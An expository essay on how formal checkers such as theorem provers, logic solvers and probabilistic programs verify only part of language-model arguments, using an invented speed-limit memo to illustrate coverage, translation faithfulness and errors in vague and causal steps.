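# Streetlight bias in the formal checking of model arguments

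## What a formal critic checks, and what it leaves

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look, whether or not the missing thing is likely to be there. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

The same bias can affect how people check arguments written by language models. These arguments usually mix arithmetic, deduction, claims about causes, and judgements about what is worth doing. Very reliable software exists for checking the arithmetic and deduction, but nothing comparable exists for the causal claims and value judgements. A reviewer who relies only on the software therefore checks the steps that are easy to check and leaves the rest unexamined.

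A *formal critic* is a theorem prover, logic solver or probabilistic program that someone uses to check reasoning from a language model. A *mixed argument* is one in which some steps will go into a formal language and others will not, or only with a change of meaning. Here is an invented example. A city has tried a lower speed limit on a few pilot streets and asks a model whether to extend it. The model writes a memo in six steps:

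- S1: Injuries on the pilot streets fell from 120 to 90, or 25%.
- S2: A 25% fall on 800 citywide injuries is 200 fewer.
- S3: The lower limit caused the fall.
- S4: The delay to drivers is modest.
- S5: The benefit outweighs the delay.
- S6: A measure whose benefit outweighs its cost should be adopted, so the city should adopt the lower limit.

A formal critic can check S1, S2 and the inference in S6. It cannot settle S3, S4 or S5 as they stand.

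### Three kinds of checker

A theorem prover works on statements in an artificial language with exact rules. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that Lean, a widely used prover, separates finding a proof from checking it. A human, an AI system or a "tactic" (a small program that automates routine steps) searches for a proof, and then a small program called the kernel checks the result. The search can be sloppy because the kernel should reject a bad proof whatever its origin. With other provers, such as Prover9, the user supplies premises and a conclusion, and the program searches for a derivation until it finds one or runs out of time.

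For S2, the formal statement would be that a quarter of 800 is 200, and the proof is trivial. For S6, it would have two premises: the benefit of this measure outweighs its cost, and the city should adopt any measure whose benefit outweighs its cost. The conclusion would be that the city should adopt this measure, which a prover can also derive quickly.

Lean's kernel checks whether a theorem has a valid proof, but not what the theorem's statement means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, separates these two questions, while Lean's home page advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness". Users should also list the axioms behind a proof, which are the statements Lean took as given. Three standard axioms are harmless, but a theorem that relies on any other is only as good as that axiom. If someone entered S3 as an axiom, Lean would accept whatever followed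 from it, and S3 would appear in the list.

The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for high-risk cases. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof proves that exact statement. Even then, the manual lists human error in the statement among the remaining risks.

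A logic solver checks whether all the formulas in a given set can be true together. To test whether some premises entail a step, the user adds the negation of the step to the premises. If no assignment of values makes the whole set true, the step follows. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) used the solver Z3 in this way to check arguments written by a language model. Its system takes the steps in order and classifies each translated step as entailed by what came before, contradicted by it, or merely consistent with it.

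Feng and colleagues' worked example concerns Charlie, born in 2005, and the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The birth year alone does not entail this, so a language model proposes a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step follows once this premise is added. They write that their system would have found a contradiction if the step had instead put Charlie at 15 at most. But the formulas they print do not produce one, because an upper limit of 18 is compatible with Charlie being 15 or younger. The step would come out as consistent but unsupported. A human reader knows that someone born in 2005 was at least 17 in 2023 and supplies this lower limit without noticing, but the solver uses only the formulas, which do not include it.

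Probabilistic programs deal with uncertain quantities. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition in which they are ordinary programs that can also draw values at random and condition on observations. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a four-line example that tosses two fair coins and then observes that at least one came up heads. Of the four equally likely outcomes, the observation rules out tails-tails and leaves three, so the chance that the first coin is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Real programs work on the same principle, but they have far more variables and the computer estimates the answer. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes work by Wong and colleagues that uses language models to translate ordinary language into probabilistic code.

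A probabilistic program could test whether the fall in S1 of the memo might be luck. Suppose the two counts cover equal periods, and each of the 210 injuries was equally likely to land in either one. Then 90 or fewer would land in the second period about 2% of the time. That is some evidence of a real change, but not that the speed limit caused it, because the program doesn't model causes. It also treats every injury as independent, although one crash can hurt four people. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a model as "a stand-in, an imposter" for the system of interest, and the 2% is a probability calculated within such a model.

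### Validity, soundness and faithful translation

These tools check only formulas. A pass shows that the argument is right only if the premises are true and the formulas translate the argument accurately.

An argument is *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. S6 is also valid, but it has not been shown to be sound until someone establishes S5 and the rule about costs and benefits. If the delay outweighs the benefit, S6 is still valid, but the memo gives the city no good reason to act.

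Logicians also call a whole system of rules "sound" when everything derivable in it is valid. A prover that is sound in this sense will still pass an unsound argument whenever the inference is valid but a premise is false.

Validity is also a standard only for deductive arguments. Stanford's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* contrasts deductive arguments, which are supposed to guarantee their conclusions, with inductive ones, whose premises offer only some grounds. The move from S1 to S3 is inductive, so a prover will fail to derive S3 from S1 even if there is excellent evidence for the causal claim.

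The other gap is translation. *Autoformalization* is machine translation from natural language into a formal language. A *faithful translation* is a formal statement that keeps the meaning of the original sentence, but ordinary sentences do not always have one obvious meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", which can mean that they are paying dignitaries a visit or that they are themselves dignitaries from elsewhere. If we add the premise that visiting dignitaries is boring, the conclusion that the King and Queen are doing something boring follows only on the first reading, so whoever writes the formula has to choose a reading.

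S2 has a less obvious ambiguity. The arithmetic is correct, but a council member will probably read S2 as a forecast that the lower limit would prevent 200 injuries a year across the city. That forecast depends on the pilot streets resembling the rest of the city. The formula "a quarter of 800 is 200" matches the words of S2 but omits the forecast that most readers will take from them.

To test a translation for faithfulness, a program could check that a valid step becomes a true formal statement, a requirement that *FaithformBench* (2026) states for single reasoning steps. This is necessary but far from sufficient, since a translator that turned every step into "1 = 1" would pass. A faithful translator also has to translate bad steps as bad steps. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of relating a sentence that people read under tacit conventions to an expression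 whose meaning is exactly specified. A programmer can run code against tests, but no such test exists for faithfulness. A solver can compare one formula with another, as the equivalence check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) does, but no procedure decides whether one ordinary text supports another.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) did both the reasoning and the translation on a set of tax-law questions, 15.2% of its arguments passed every check that Feng and colleagues applied. Of those, 87% reached the right answer, compared with 80% of all arguments, so passing was some evidence that an answer was right. But a sound argument has a true conclusion, so each of the 13% that passed and still got the answer wrong must contain a false premise or a mistranslation, unless the benchmark's answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues accept that their method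 proves the formal version follows from the premises it found, but cannot guarantee that the premises or the original text are correct.

### Coverage and remainder

*Coverage* is the share of an argument's steps that a formal critic translated faithfully and decided. For the memo it is 3 of 6, or 50%. The *remainder* is everything the critic did not check, including premises and wording as well as whole steps. Here it contains S3, S4 and S5, the rule at the start of S6, whether the pilot streets resemble the city, and the injury counts. The critic confirmed that 90 is 25% less than 120, but did not check either count against the city's records.

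The 50% figure counts all steps equally, although the case for the lower limit fails without S3 and would still hold with a small error in S2. It also depends on how the text is divided into steps. Splitting S2 into two sums would raise coverage to 4 of 7, or 57%, even though nothing new had been checked.

Working systems record something close to coverage. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) have a language model break its reasoning into separate derivations, each with a list of the statements it rests on. Prover9 then tries to prove each derivation from its own list, and the system labels the whole argument fully, partially or not validated according to the share that succeeds. That share differs from coverage in two ways. First, it counts only proved steps, so it leaves out both steps that fail translation and steps that are plainly wrong. Canoğlu and Qara do not treat a failure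 as proof of error. Other systems handle untranslatable steps differently. Feng and colleagues mark some steps as untranslatable, while the prompt in *Safe* (2025) includes a note that some steps may exceed what Lean can express. Second, the share does not measure whether the translation was faithful.

The second difference causes measurable errors, though few on these puzzles. When the language model answers "uncertain", the system of Canoğlu and Qara asks the prover to try again from the original premises plus the derivations it has already proved, and changes the answer if it finds a proof. Over four logic benchmarks and five models, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. In each of those 19, the prover had derived a conclusion or its negation from premises that, according to the benchmark, neither prove nor disprove it. Prover9 is unlikely to have made an invalid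 inference, so the more plausible cause is mistranslation or, occasionally, a wrong label. Translation is probably more accurate on these benchmarks, whose problems were written for logic, than it would be on a policy memo.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, sort questions about argument graphs by which method can answer them. In these graphs, claims are nodes, and links show which claims support or attack which others. Exact checks can answer structural questions, such as whether a required field is missing or whether the support runs in a circle. Solvers can determine whether the main claim survives the attacks in the graph. It takes judgement to decide whether the links make sense and whether the graph matches the text at all. In the memo, a structural check could confirm that S6 rests on S5 and that S5 does not rest on S6, but S5 could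 still be false.

### Three separate claims

Worries about partial checking tend to run together three claims, and each of them can be true while the other two are false.

*Concentration* is a rise in the remainder's share of surviving errors that happens because the check removed errors elsewhere. Suppose the memo's first draft has two errors: S2 gives 250 where it should give 200, and S3 is false because roadworks had diverted traffic from the pilot streets. The critic catches the error in S2 and the model corrects it. The remainder's share of the errors rises from half to all, although the memo has improved.

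*Displacement* is a rise in the number of errors in the remainder, caused by checking the other steps. Now suppose the arithmetic was right and only S3 was wrong. Because a critic will check the sums, the model puts its effort there and carelessly makes an error in S4 that it would otherwise have avoided. The remainder now has two errors instead of one. This is displacement without concentration, because the critic removed no errors and the share of errors in the remainder was 100% both before and after.

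*Trust spillover* is a rise in a reader's belief in the remainder after the checked steps pass. For example, a council member gives S3 even odds, then moves to 70% after learning that Lean accepted S1, S2 and the inference in S6, even though the memo hasn't changed. Some increase might be reasonable, since a writer who is careful with sums may be careful generally. The worry is that the increase will be larger than the pass can justify.

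| Invented case | Errors in the checked steps | Errors in the remainder | Share in the remainder | Reader's belief in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration only | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 100% | 50% → 50% |
| Displacement only | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 100% → 100% | 50% → 50% |
| Trust spillover only | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 100% → 100% | 50% → 70% |

The three also require different evidence. Counting errors before and after a check is enough to measure concentration. Measuring displacement requires a comparison with what the same writer would have produced without expecting a check, and measuring trust spillover requires evidence from readers. No published experiment seems to have measured any of them on a mixed argument like the memo.

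Bąba and Chudziak had a language model fill in argument graphs for 112 short texts. Three of the fields had a closed list of permitted values. A fourth, the type of reasoning in each argument, took free text, with an informal instruction to use a standard classification. The model always followed the closed lists. Every violation they report was in the fourth field, where the model entered an invalid type for 27 of 385 arguments, spread over 24 graphs. Neither the exact checker nor a language-model reviewer had any criterion for catching these errors. Bąba and Chudziak did not also run the task with the fourth field closed or the other three open, so the result doesn't show what effect the closed lists had. They may have prevented errors in their own fields, or pushed errors into the fourth, or done neither, if naming a type of reasoning is just harder.

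## How checking systems treat steps they cannot translate

A system that checks a model's reasoning usually splits the text into steps, translates each step into a formal language, tries to prove or refute each translation, combines the verdicts, and reports the outcome to a reader or the model.

How a system splits text into steps also affects the outcome. *Safe* describes a system for checking maths solutions whose designers first tried splitting the text at full stops and line breaks. This produced fragments and sometimes cut a number in half at its decimal point, so they came to prefer splitting with a language model. In the speed-limit memo, a splitter that cut S6 at the word "so" would leave the rule about costs and benefits as a separate step, and no prover could derive that rule from the rest of the memo.

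The arithmetic in S2 is easy to translate, but S4 ("The delay to drivers is modest") leaves the translator three options. It can leave the sentence untranslated. It can put a number on "modest", say under two minutes a trip, which means checking a claim the memo never made. Or it can invent a symbol, DelayIsModest, that is simply true or false. Logic solvers allow this last option, and Feng and colleagues use it. When their translator has no symbol for something, it declares a new one and tries again, up to three times. S4 would then count as translated, but the solver would still have no information about delays. It could derive DelayIsModest only from premises that already settle whether the delay is modest.

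The third stage ends in a proof, a refutation or neither. "Neither" can mean that the step is false, that it is true but too hard for the prover, or that the translation was bad. The system then needs a rule for combining proofs, refutations and unresolved steps into one verdict, and existing systems use quite different rules.

### Scores and second attempts

The system in *Safe* gives each step one of four states: no verification required, failed translation, proved, or translated but not proved. There is no state for a refuted step. The translator, GPT-4o, also selects which steps need no verification. It is prompted to check every numerical operation, but to answer "False" if a step is simple and intuitive. The prompt allows only a theorem or "False" as an answer, so a step that Lean cannot express may be put in the same category as one too obvious to check.

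An untranslated step carries no fixed penalty. A small neural network scores the solution from 0 to 1 based on the sequence of states. It was trained on solutions with known answers to recognize which sequences tend to lead to correct ones, and about 2,000 solutions were generally enough. Its input doesn't include the text, so it can't distinguish a harmless remark from a false claim if both failed to translate. The system then combines this score with one from a second model, which processes the text, and picks the best of five solutions.

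Of the 43,652 steps in the published counts, 30,809 became valid Lean statements (70.6%, although the paper prints 72.2%). The prover proved 25,017 of these, or 57% of all steps. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of the translations to be well aligned with the original step. If we accept its judgements, roughly 44% to 57% of all steps were both well translated and proved, depending on how many of the poor translations were proved. The steps came from solutions to maths problems, which should suit Lean far better than a policy memo does.

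Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that the prover failed to prove. When Llama 3.1 wrote solutions to a standard set of 500 maths problems, choosing among them by the states alone gave 55.1% accuracy. The best model that read the text gave 58.1%, and adding the states raised that by only about two points, to 60.0%.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, also turn verdicts into scores, but they act on the score while the model is still writing. Their system breaks each step into the context it uses, the background assumptions it needs and the conclusion it draws. It then computes

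score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification,

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Fidelity is 1 if the premises are grounded in the problem, acceptable as common sense and consistent with each other, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion, 0 if it refutes it, and a fixed value in between if it can do neither. A step whose translation is still malformed after several attempts also gets 0 for verification. On this part of the score, then, a step that will not go into logic does as badly as a step that the solver has shown to be false.

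If a step's score or the running average falls below a threshold, the system discards the step and has the model write another. For the memo, this would favor replacing "the delay is modest" with something that translates. The replacement might be a better claim, such as a measured delay, or just a different one.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight reasoning benchmarks. The share of steps that failed the solver's checks fell in 52 of the 56 combinations, stayed the same in one, and rose in three, all of them with Gemini 2.5. In the unchanged case, Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of science questions without writing any steps, so it scored 100% unverified even though 88% of its answers were right.

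A larger verified share did not reliably mean better answers. With GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the unverified share fell from 46% to 16%, but accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. In an experiment on tax-law questions with Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by about ten points whether the unverified share rose or fell. Before any intervention, the model got 53% right, with 39% of its steps unverified. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only fidelity, it got 64% right with 49% unverified. When they rewarded only the solver's verdict, it got 62.5% right with 8% unverified.

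*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the model. While solving a maths problem, the model can pause and submit a step for checking. A translator writes the step in Lean, the system translates the Lean back into English, and a language model judges whether the two English versions match. If they do, a prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The model receives one of three answers: correct, incorrect or verification failure. Verification failure covers failed translations and statements that the prover could neither prove nor refute. After a verification failure, the model may keep the step if it proceeds cautiously and checks the step itself.

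This works well in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, the share of problems DeepSeek-V3.2 solved rose from 49% to 75%, averaged over five runs. The reported "CoT coverage" is also high, at 87% on the easier MATH problems and 76% on AIME. But this is the share of *formalized* steps that the prover proved, so it excludes steps that failed to translate. It also excludes steps that the model never submitted to the checker, which it called 5.5 times per problem on MATH and 10.4 times on AIME.

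Human experts examined a sample of the translations and found 86% of them faithful on MATH and 80% on AIME. An unfaithful translation can let a false step pass the check. Later proofs can then rely on that step, because the system stores each step that passes and gives it to the translator as a hypothesis for later ones.

### Missing premises

The system of Feng and colleagues does not pass an argument if it cannot translate one of the steps, but it adds a new premise when a step only lacks support, as in the example about Charlie's age.

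Most of the arguments that pass do so because of these added premises. Feng and colleagues ran a version of their system with premise generation turned off, and the pass rates collapsed:

| Questions | Pass rate without added premises | Pass rate with added premises |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial rule puzzles | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Biomedicine | 2.9% | 25.3% |
| Tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Listing the missing premises is useful, because nearly all ordinary arguments leave something unsaid. But a premise can be as strong as the step it supports. In Feng and colleagues' worked example, the first premise is identical to the first step. That is harmless there, since the question gives Charlie's birth year. However, adding the premise "the lower limit caused the fall" would let S3 of the memo through in the same way, because S3 follows directly from it.

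Another language model can check whether a premise is attributable to the source text or acceptable as common sense. On the tax-law questions, it approved 93.5% of the premises drawn from the text and 83.9% of the common-sense ones, rejecting about one in six of the latter. But a model that would write S3 may well accept it too.

When an argument failed, Feng and colleagues also showed the model the errors and asked for a revision. On tax law, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, while the share of right answers rose from 80.0% to 81.4%. On the rule puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Revision mostly reduced contradictions and unsupported steps, while the rate of translation failures hardly changed.

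A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained in two stages. First it imitated arguments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had passed the check. Compared with imitating randomly chosen arguments, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on biomedical questions and from 47.3% to 51.1% on the rule puzzles, so the check was selecting better examples. In the second stage the model learned to prefer arguments that passed over arguments that failed. Pass rates rose again, from 22.9% to 26.8% on biomedicine and from 23.2% to 27.8% on the puzzles, but accuracy barely changed, from 79.7% to 79.4% and from 51.1% to 51.8%. These figures cannot show whether the location of the remaining errors also changed.

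Premises matter just as much in Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A company first has its written policy translated into logical rules, which its experts can review. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy together.

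In one example, a park has complicated admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that it isn't. Two Claude models accepted this answer as valid. The solver found that the answer depends on whether the senior buys 15 credits first, which nobody had mentioned. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but a visitor who buys the credits first pays about $35.34. Formal critics work best in cases like this, where the rules are written down and the question involves only arithmetic and logic.

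The service has separate labels for text that is too complex, text that the translators translate in different ways, and text that they cannot express in the policy's vocabulary. In the last case, it returns the untranslated passages, and the company running the chatbot then has to decide what to do with an answer that is partly valid and partly untranslated.

An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, but they use the word differently from logicians. Their figure is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong "valid" verdicts, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. On their benchmark of 1,689 decisions, the strictest setting wrongly approved 10 answers, which gives 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers in total, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It also approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%.

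Low approval rates may be acceptable where a wrong approval would do serious harm. An and colleagues compared their service with a language model that judged the answers after extended reasoning. The model approved 55% of the valid answers, but it made 49 wrong approvals, while the service made 10. These figures do not measure the service's coverage, which is how much of each answer it translated.

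The 99% doesn't cover the premises either. Suppose the city's policy is to adopt any measure whose benefit outweighs its cost. The service could translate the memo's S5 as a premise and the recommendation as a conclusion, and return "valid". It would reject S5 only if S5 contradicted the policy, and no policy of this kind contains the facts about this particular speed limit.

### Translations that repair the mistake

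Sometimes the translator turns a wrong step into a correct formula, and the prover then proves it. *FaithformBench* calls this *silent correction*. Unlike a failed translation, it leaves no record of a problem. Suppose the memo's S2 said that a quarter of 800 is 250. If the translator writes 200 in the formula, perhaps because it was trained on so many correct sums, Lean accepts the formula and the system marks S2 as proved, even though the memo still says 250.

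To measure how often this happens, the benchmark takes reasoning steps that people have marked as valid and alters each one so that it should become invalid. Each translator then formalizes both versions. If a prover can prove the formal version of an altered step, the translator has almost certainly corrected it. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on how often translators correct steps, because the prover will miss some provable statements. The benchmark covers 12,784 steps from four mathematical datasets, plus their altered versions.

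In one subtle case, the original step contained the number 45 and the altered version contained 51. A translator called Kimina correctly treated the unknown x as a real number in the original, but treated it as a natural number in the altered version. The problem included the equation 3ˣ = 5, which has a real solution but no natural one. The altered version's premises were therefore contradictory, so anything followed from them, including the wrong conclusion.

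Some systems guard against this trick. Hu and colleagues check that the premises can all be true together, and An and colleagues use a separate label for premises that contradict the policy. Such a test would probably have caught the Kimina example. It would not catch a translator that writes 200 instead of 250, because the resulting formula contains no contradiction.

All four specially trained translators in the benchmark silently corrected many wrong steps. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did this much less often. Among the specially trained translators, those that were better at formalizing correct steps were also more likely to repair wrong ones. This is a problem for system designers, who would naturally choose the translator that succeeds most often on correct mathematics. Ospanov and colleagues used a translator from Goedel, one of the four specially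 trained families, although their comparison of the two English versions should catch some of the repairs.

Silent correction also makes a high proof rate ambiguous, because the steps may have been right or the translator may have corrected them. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by testing the system on deliberately wrong steps, not just on the steps its model happened to write.

### Probabilistic checks

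A probabilistic program may look like a way round the problem, since it can handle claims that are likely but not provable. S1 of the memo is a good candidate. The earlier test of whether its fall was luck has a common shorthand, the z-score. This divides the difference between the two counts by the standard deviation it would have if nothing had changed, which is about the square root of their sum:

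z = (120 − 90) / √(120 + 90) = 30 / 14.49 ≈ 2.07.

The conventional cut-off is 1.96, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time, so the check passes and the fall looks real. But the result depends on injuries being independent. If one crash in ten hurt two people and the rest hurt one, z would drop to 1.90, and the same two counts would fail the check. The memo contains nothing about crashes, so whoever writes the program has to choose whether to assume independence.

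The choices matter even more for S3, the claim that the lower limit caused the fall. A small invented program compares two explanations, that the limit cut the injury rate by a quarter and that nothing changed. The counts are about 8.6 times as likely under the first, so the program multiplies the starting odds by 8.6 and reports the new probability. A second version adds the roadworks that may have diverted traffic and assumes they would also have cut injuries by a quarter.

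| Explanations in the program | Starting probability that the limit caused the fall | Probability after seeing the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, or no change | 50% | 90% |
| Limit, or no change | 10% | 49% |
| Limit, roadworks, or no change | 33% | 47% |

All three calculations are correct. The counts fit the limit and the roadworks equally well, so once both are in the program, it gives them equal credit. The list of explanations and the starting probabilities determine the result, and neither comes from the data.

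In systems like that of Wong and colleagues, the language model that writes the program supplies both unless a person steps in. If the model overlooked the roadworks when it wrote the memo, it will probably overlook them again in the program. The reader would then see a 90% probability next to S3, which would look much more like a check than the sentence alone did. A traffic engineer who knew about the roadworks could correct the program in a minute, but the correction would depend on what the engineer knew.

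### One memo under four rules

Suppose a system checks the whole memo and confirms the three steps it can check, which leaves S3, S4 and S5 undecided. There are four simple rules for combining these verdicts.

| Rule for S3, S4 and S5 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 3 of 3 checked steps pass | Pass |
| Fail them | 3 of 6 steps have no support | Fail |
| Assume them as premises | Every step follows | Pass, if the premises are true |
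| Lower the score | Between 50% and 100% | Depends on the penalty and the pass mark |

Under the last rule, each proved step earns one point and each untranslated step earns a fraction of a point. Logic does not determine the fraction or the pass mark. If the pass mark is 70%, the memo passes when the fraction is a half, because it scores 4.5 out of 6 (75%), and fails when the fraction is zero, because it scores 3 out of 6 (50%).

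Real systems mix these rules. Ospanov and colleagues allow a model to continue after a verification failure, which is close to skipping. Scores like those of Hu and colleagues follow the last rule, while the network in *Safe* learns its own penalty from past solutions. Feng and colleagues use both the second and third rules, so the result for S4 in their system would depend on how the translator handles "modest". The memo fails if the translator leaves the word untranslated, but S4 passes if the translator creates the symbol DelayIsModest and a judge accepts the matching premise.

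The verdict also doesn't depend on whether the untranslated steps are true. Two memos with the same text might both credit the speed limit with reducing injuries. The first is correct, but in the second case roadworks caused the whole reduction. The proofs and gaps are the same in both, so each rule gives both memos the same verdict, although only the first gives the city a good reason to act.

The third rule does have one advantage over a plain score such as "pass". The system has to write down S3, S4 and S5 as premises in order to assume them, so a council member can read the list and ask what evidence supports each one.

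## How errors survive in vague, causal and evaluative steps

A council member who asked about S3, S4 and S5 would learn three facts that the memo leaves out. The lower limit would delay each trip by about 40 seconds, drivers make 200,000 trips a day on the affected streets, and the city chose the pilot streets because they had just had an unusually bad year for injuries. These facts matter a great deal to whether the memo is right, although they don't change what a formal critic can prove about it as written.

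### Vague steps

S4 is the claim that the delay is modest. A faithful formal version would need a measure of delay (per trip or citywide), a standard of comparison, and some way to handle borderline cases. But a logic solver can pass S4 with only the symbol DelayIsModest and a matching premise.

A symbol's name has no effect on the solver. In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B." The obvious formula uses the symbols Cube, Tet and LeftOf. Renaming them P1, P2 and R leaves the formula logically identical, but nobody could then tell that it concerns cubes. Brunello and colleagues argue that a complete translation should also include a *labelling*, which gives each symbol's meaning in ordinary words, and a background theory of axioms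 such as "no cube is a tetrahedron". Most systems produce only the formula. Brunello and colleagues also found no work that explicitly evaluates a translator's choice of symbols. Researchers usually treat a correct formula as evidence that the symbols were adequate.

The missing label does real damage when a word changes its meaning between steps. In S4, "modest" describes 40 seconds on one trip. S5 needs the *total* delay to be small compared with the injuries prevented. A translator that uses one symbol for both will produce this argument:

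- The delay is modest.
- If the delay is modest, the benefit outweighs it.
- So the benefit outweighs the delay.

The solver accepts the argument when one symbol stands for both the delay per trip and the total delay, because the form is valid. With two symbols, TripDelayIsModest and TotalDelayIsModest, the inference correctly fails, because 200,000 delays of 40 seconds come to about 2,200 hours a day. Logicians call this use of one term for two meanings equivocation. Labels would help a human reader catch the mistake, but they don't affect the solver's result.

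The translator could use a number instead. If "modest" means under a minute per trip, S4 becomes "40 is less than 60", and any prover will pass it. With a cut-off of 30 seconds, the same step fails. The memo gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

A prover can conclude that an hour's delay is modest if we add the seemingly accurate rule that one extra second never turns a modest delay into a serious one. It starts with a 40-second delay, which is modest, and applies the rule 3,560 times. This is the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap.

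Fuzzy logic tries to avoid a sharp cut-off by using degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose "modest" is fully true of no delay, fully false of a two-minute delay, and declines in a straight line between them. A 40-second delay is then modest to degree 1 − 40/120 = 0.67. But someone still had to choose two minutes, and if the line reaches zero at one minute instead, the degree is 0.33. The city must also either adopt the limit or not, so the decision still needs a cut-off. In a common version of fuzzy logic, an "and" statement takes the lower of its two parts' degrees, so the contradiction "the delay is modest and not modest" comes out 0.33 true.

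Supervaluation is probably more useful for a formal critic. It counts a vague sentence as true if it is true under every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose reasonable cut-offs for "modest" run from 30 seconds to two minutes. Then a 20-second delay is modest, a three-minute delay isn't, and it is neither true nor false that the memo's 40-second delay is modest. A solver could easily test S4 against every cut-off in the range, and it would return "undecided", which seems right.

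Someone still has to choose the range, and its ends are vague too, since it could as easily start at 35 seconds as at 30. Supervaluation also only addresses where the line falls. If the argument is about total delay but the translator measured delay per trip, every cut-off in the range applies to the wrong quantity.

More attempts at translation may not help. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested language models on translating material from logic for computer science. When models worked in an agentic loop, where they could revise their own output, the loop exposed syntax errors and they wrote more statements that compiled. But the loop could not fix errors of meaning, so the pass rate did not rise to match, and the best models passed only 20.3% of the time.

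Even for logic puzzles, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists ambiguous reference, the scope of words like "every", negation, modality and unstated background knowledge among the main difficulties. The list omits vague adjectives, perhaps because people who write logic puzzles avoid them.

### Causal steps

S3 is the claim that the lower limit caused the fall in injuries. A faithful formal version has to include what would have happened under the old limit. The memo's unstated assumption is that the pilot streets would have had about 120 injuries again. The only evidence for this is the previous year's count, and the city picked these streets because that count was so high.

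Injury counts rise and fall by chance. Suppose the pilot streets average 105 injuries a year over the long run. If the variation is purely random, they will have 120 or more in about 8% of years. A city that compares a dozen similar areas and picks the worst will often pick one that just had an unlucky year. The next year's count will probably be closer to 105, even if the city does nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and in this example it accounts for half of the 30-injury drop.

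The z test from the previous section passes anyway. It is valid only if nobody selected the first count for being high. If the lower limit had done nothing, there would still have been about a 9% chance of 91 injuries or fewer in the second year, a count low enough to pass the test. The test should produce a false alarm in this direction only 2.5% of the time.

The result changes if the program uses the long-run average. A count of 90 is (105 − 90)/√105 ≈ 1.46 standard deviations below 105, well short of the 1.96 cut-off. So a probabilistic program can allow for regression to the mean if its author knows how the city chose the streets and has several more years of data. Even then, the program would show only that these two counts are weak evidence that the limit had an effect, not that it had none.

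A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, allows a stricter check. A set of rules called do-calculus determines which causal conclusions follow from the graph. These rules distinguish P(Y | X), the probability of Y where X happens to be present, from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring X about.

*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a checker that takes a graph and two causal expressions and searches for a series of permitted steps from one to the other. The paper mainly addresses correct answers that graders reject because of how they are written. On a benchmark of causal questions, exact matching marked 58% of Mistral-7B's answers correct, while DoVerifier marked 94% correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 57% and 73%.

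To apply this to the memo, let L be the lower limit, D the change in injuries from one year to the next, and B the previous year's count. If the graph has a single arrow, from L to D, then do-calculus permits

P(D | do(L)) = P(D | L),

and the before-and-after comparison counts as a measure of the limit's effect. But the previous year's count affected where the city introduced the limit, and a high count also tends to precede a fall. If the graph has arrows from B to both L and D, that step is no longer permitted. The correct expression is

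P(D | do(L)) = Σ P(D | L, B = b) × P(B = b),

where the sum runs over the possible values b of the previous year's count. In practice, the city would have to compare streets that had equally bad years, some with the lower limit and some without. The memo has no figures for streets that had a bad year and kept the old limit, so S3 remains unsupported.

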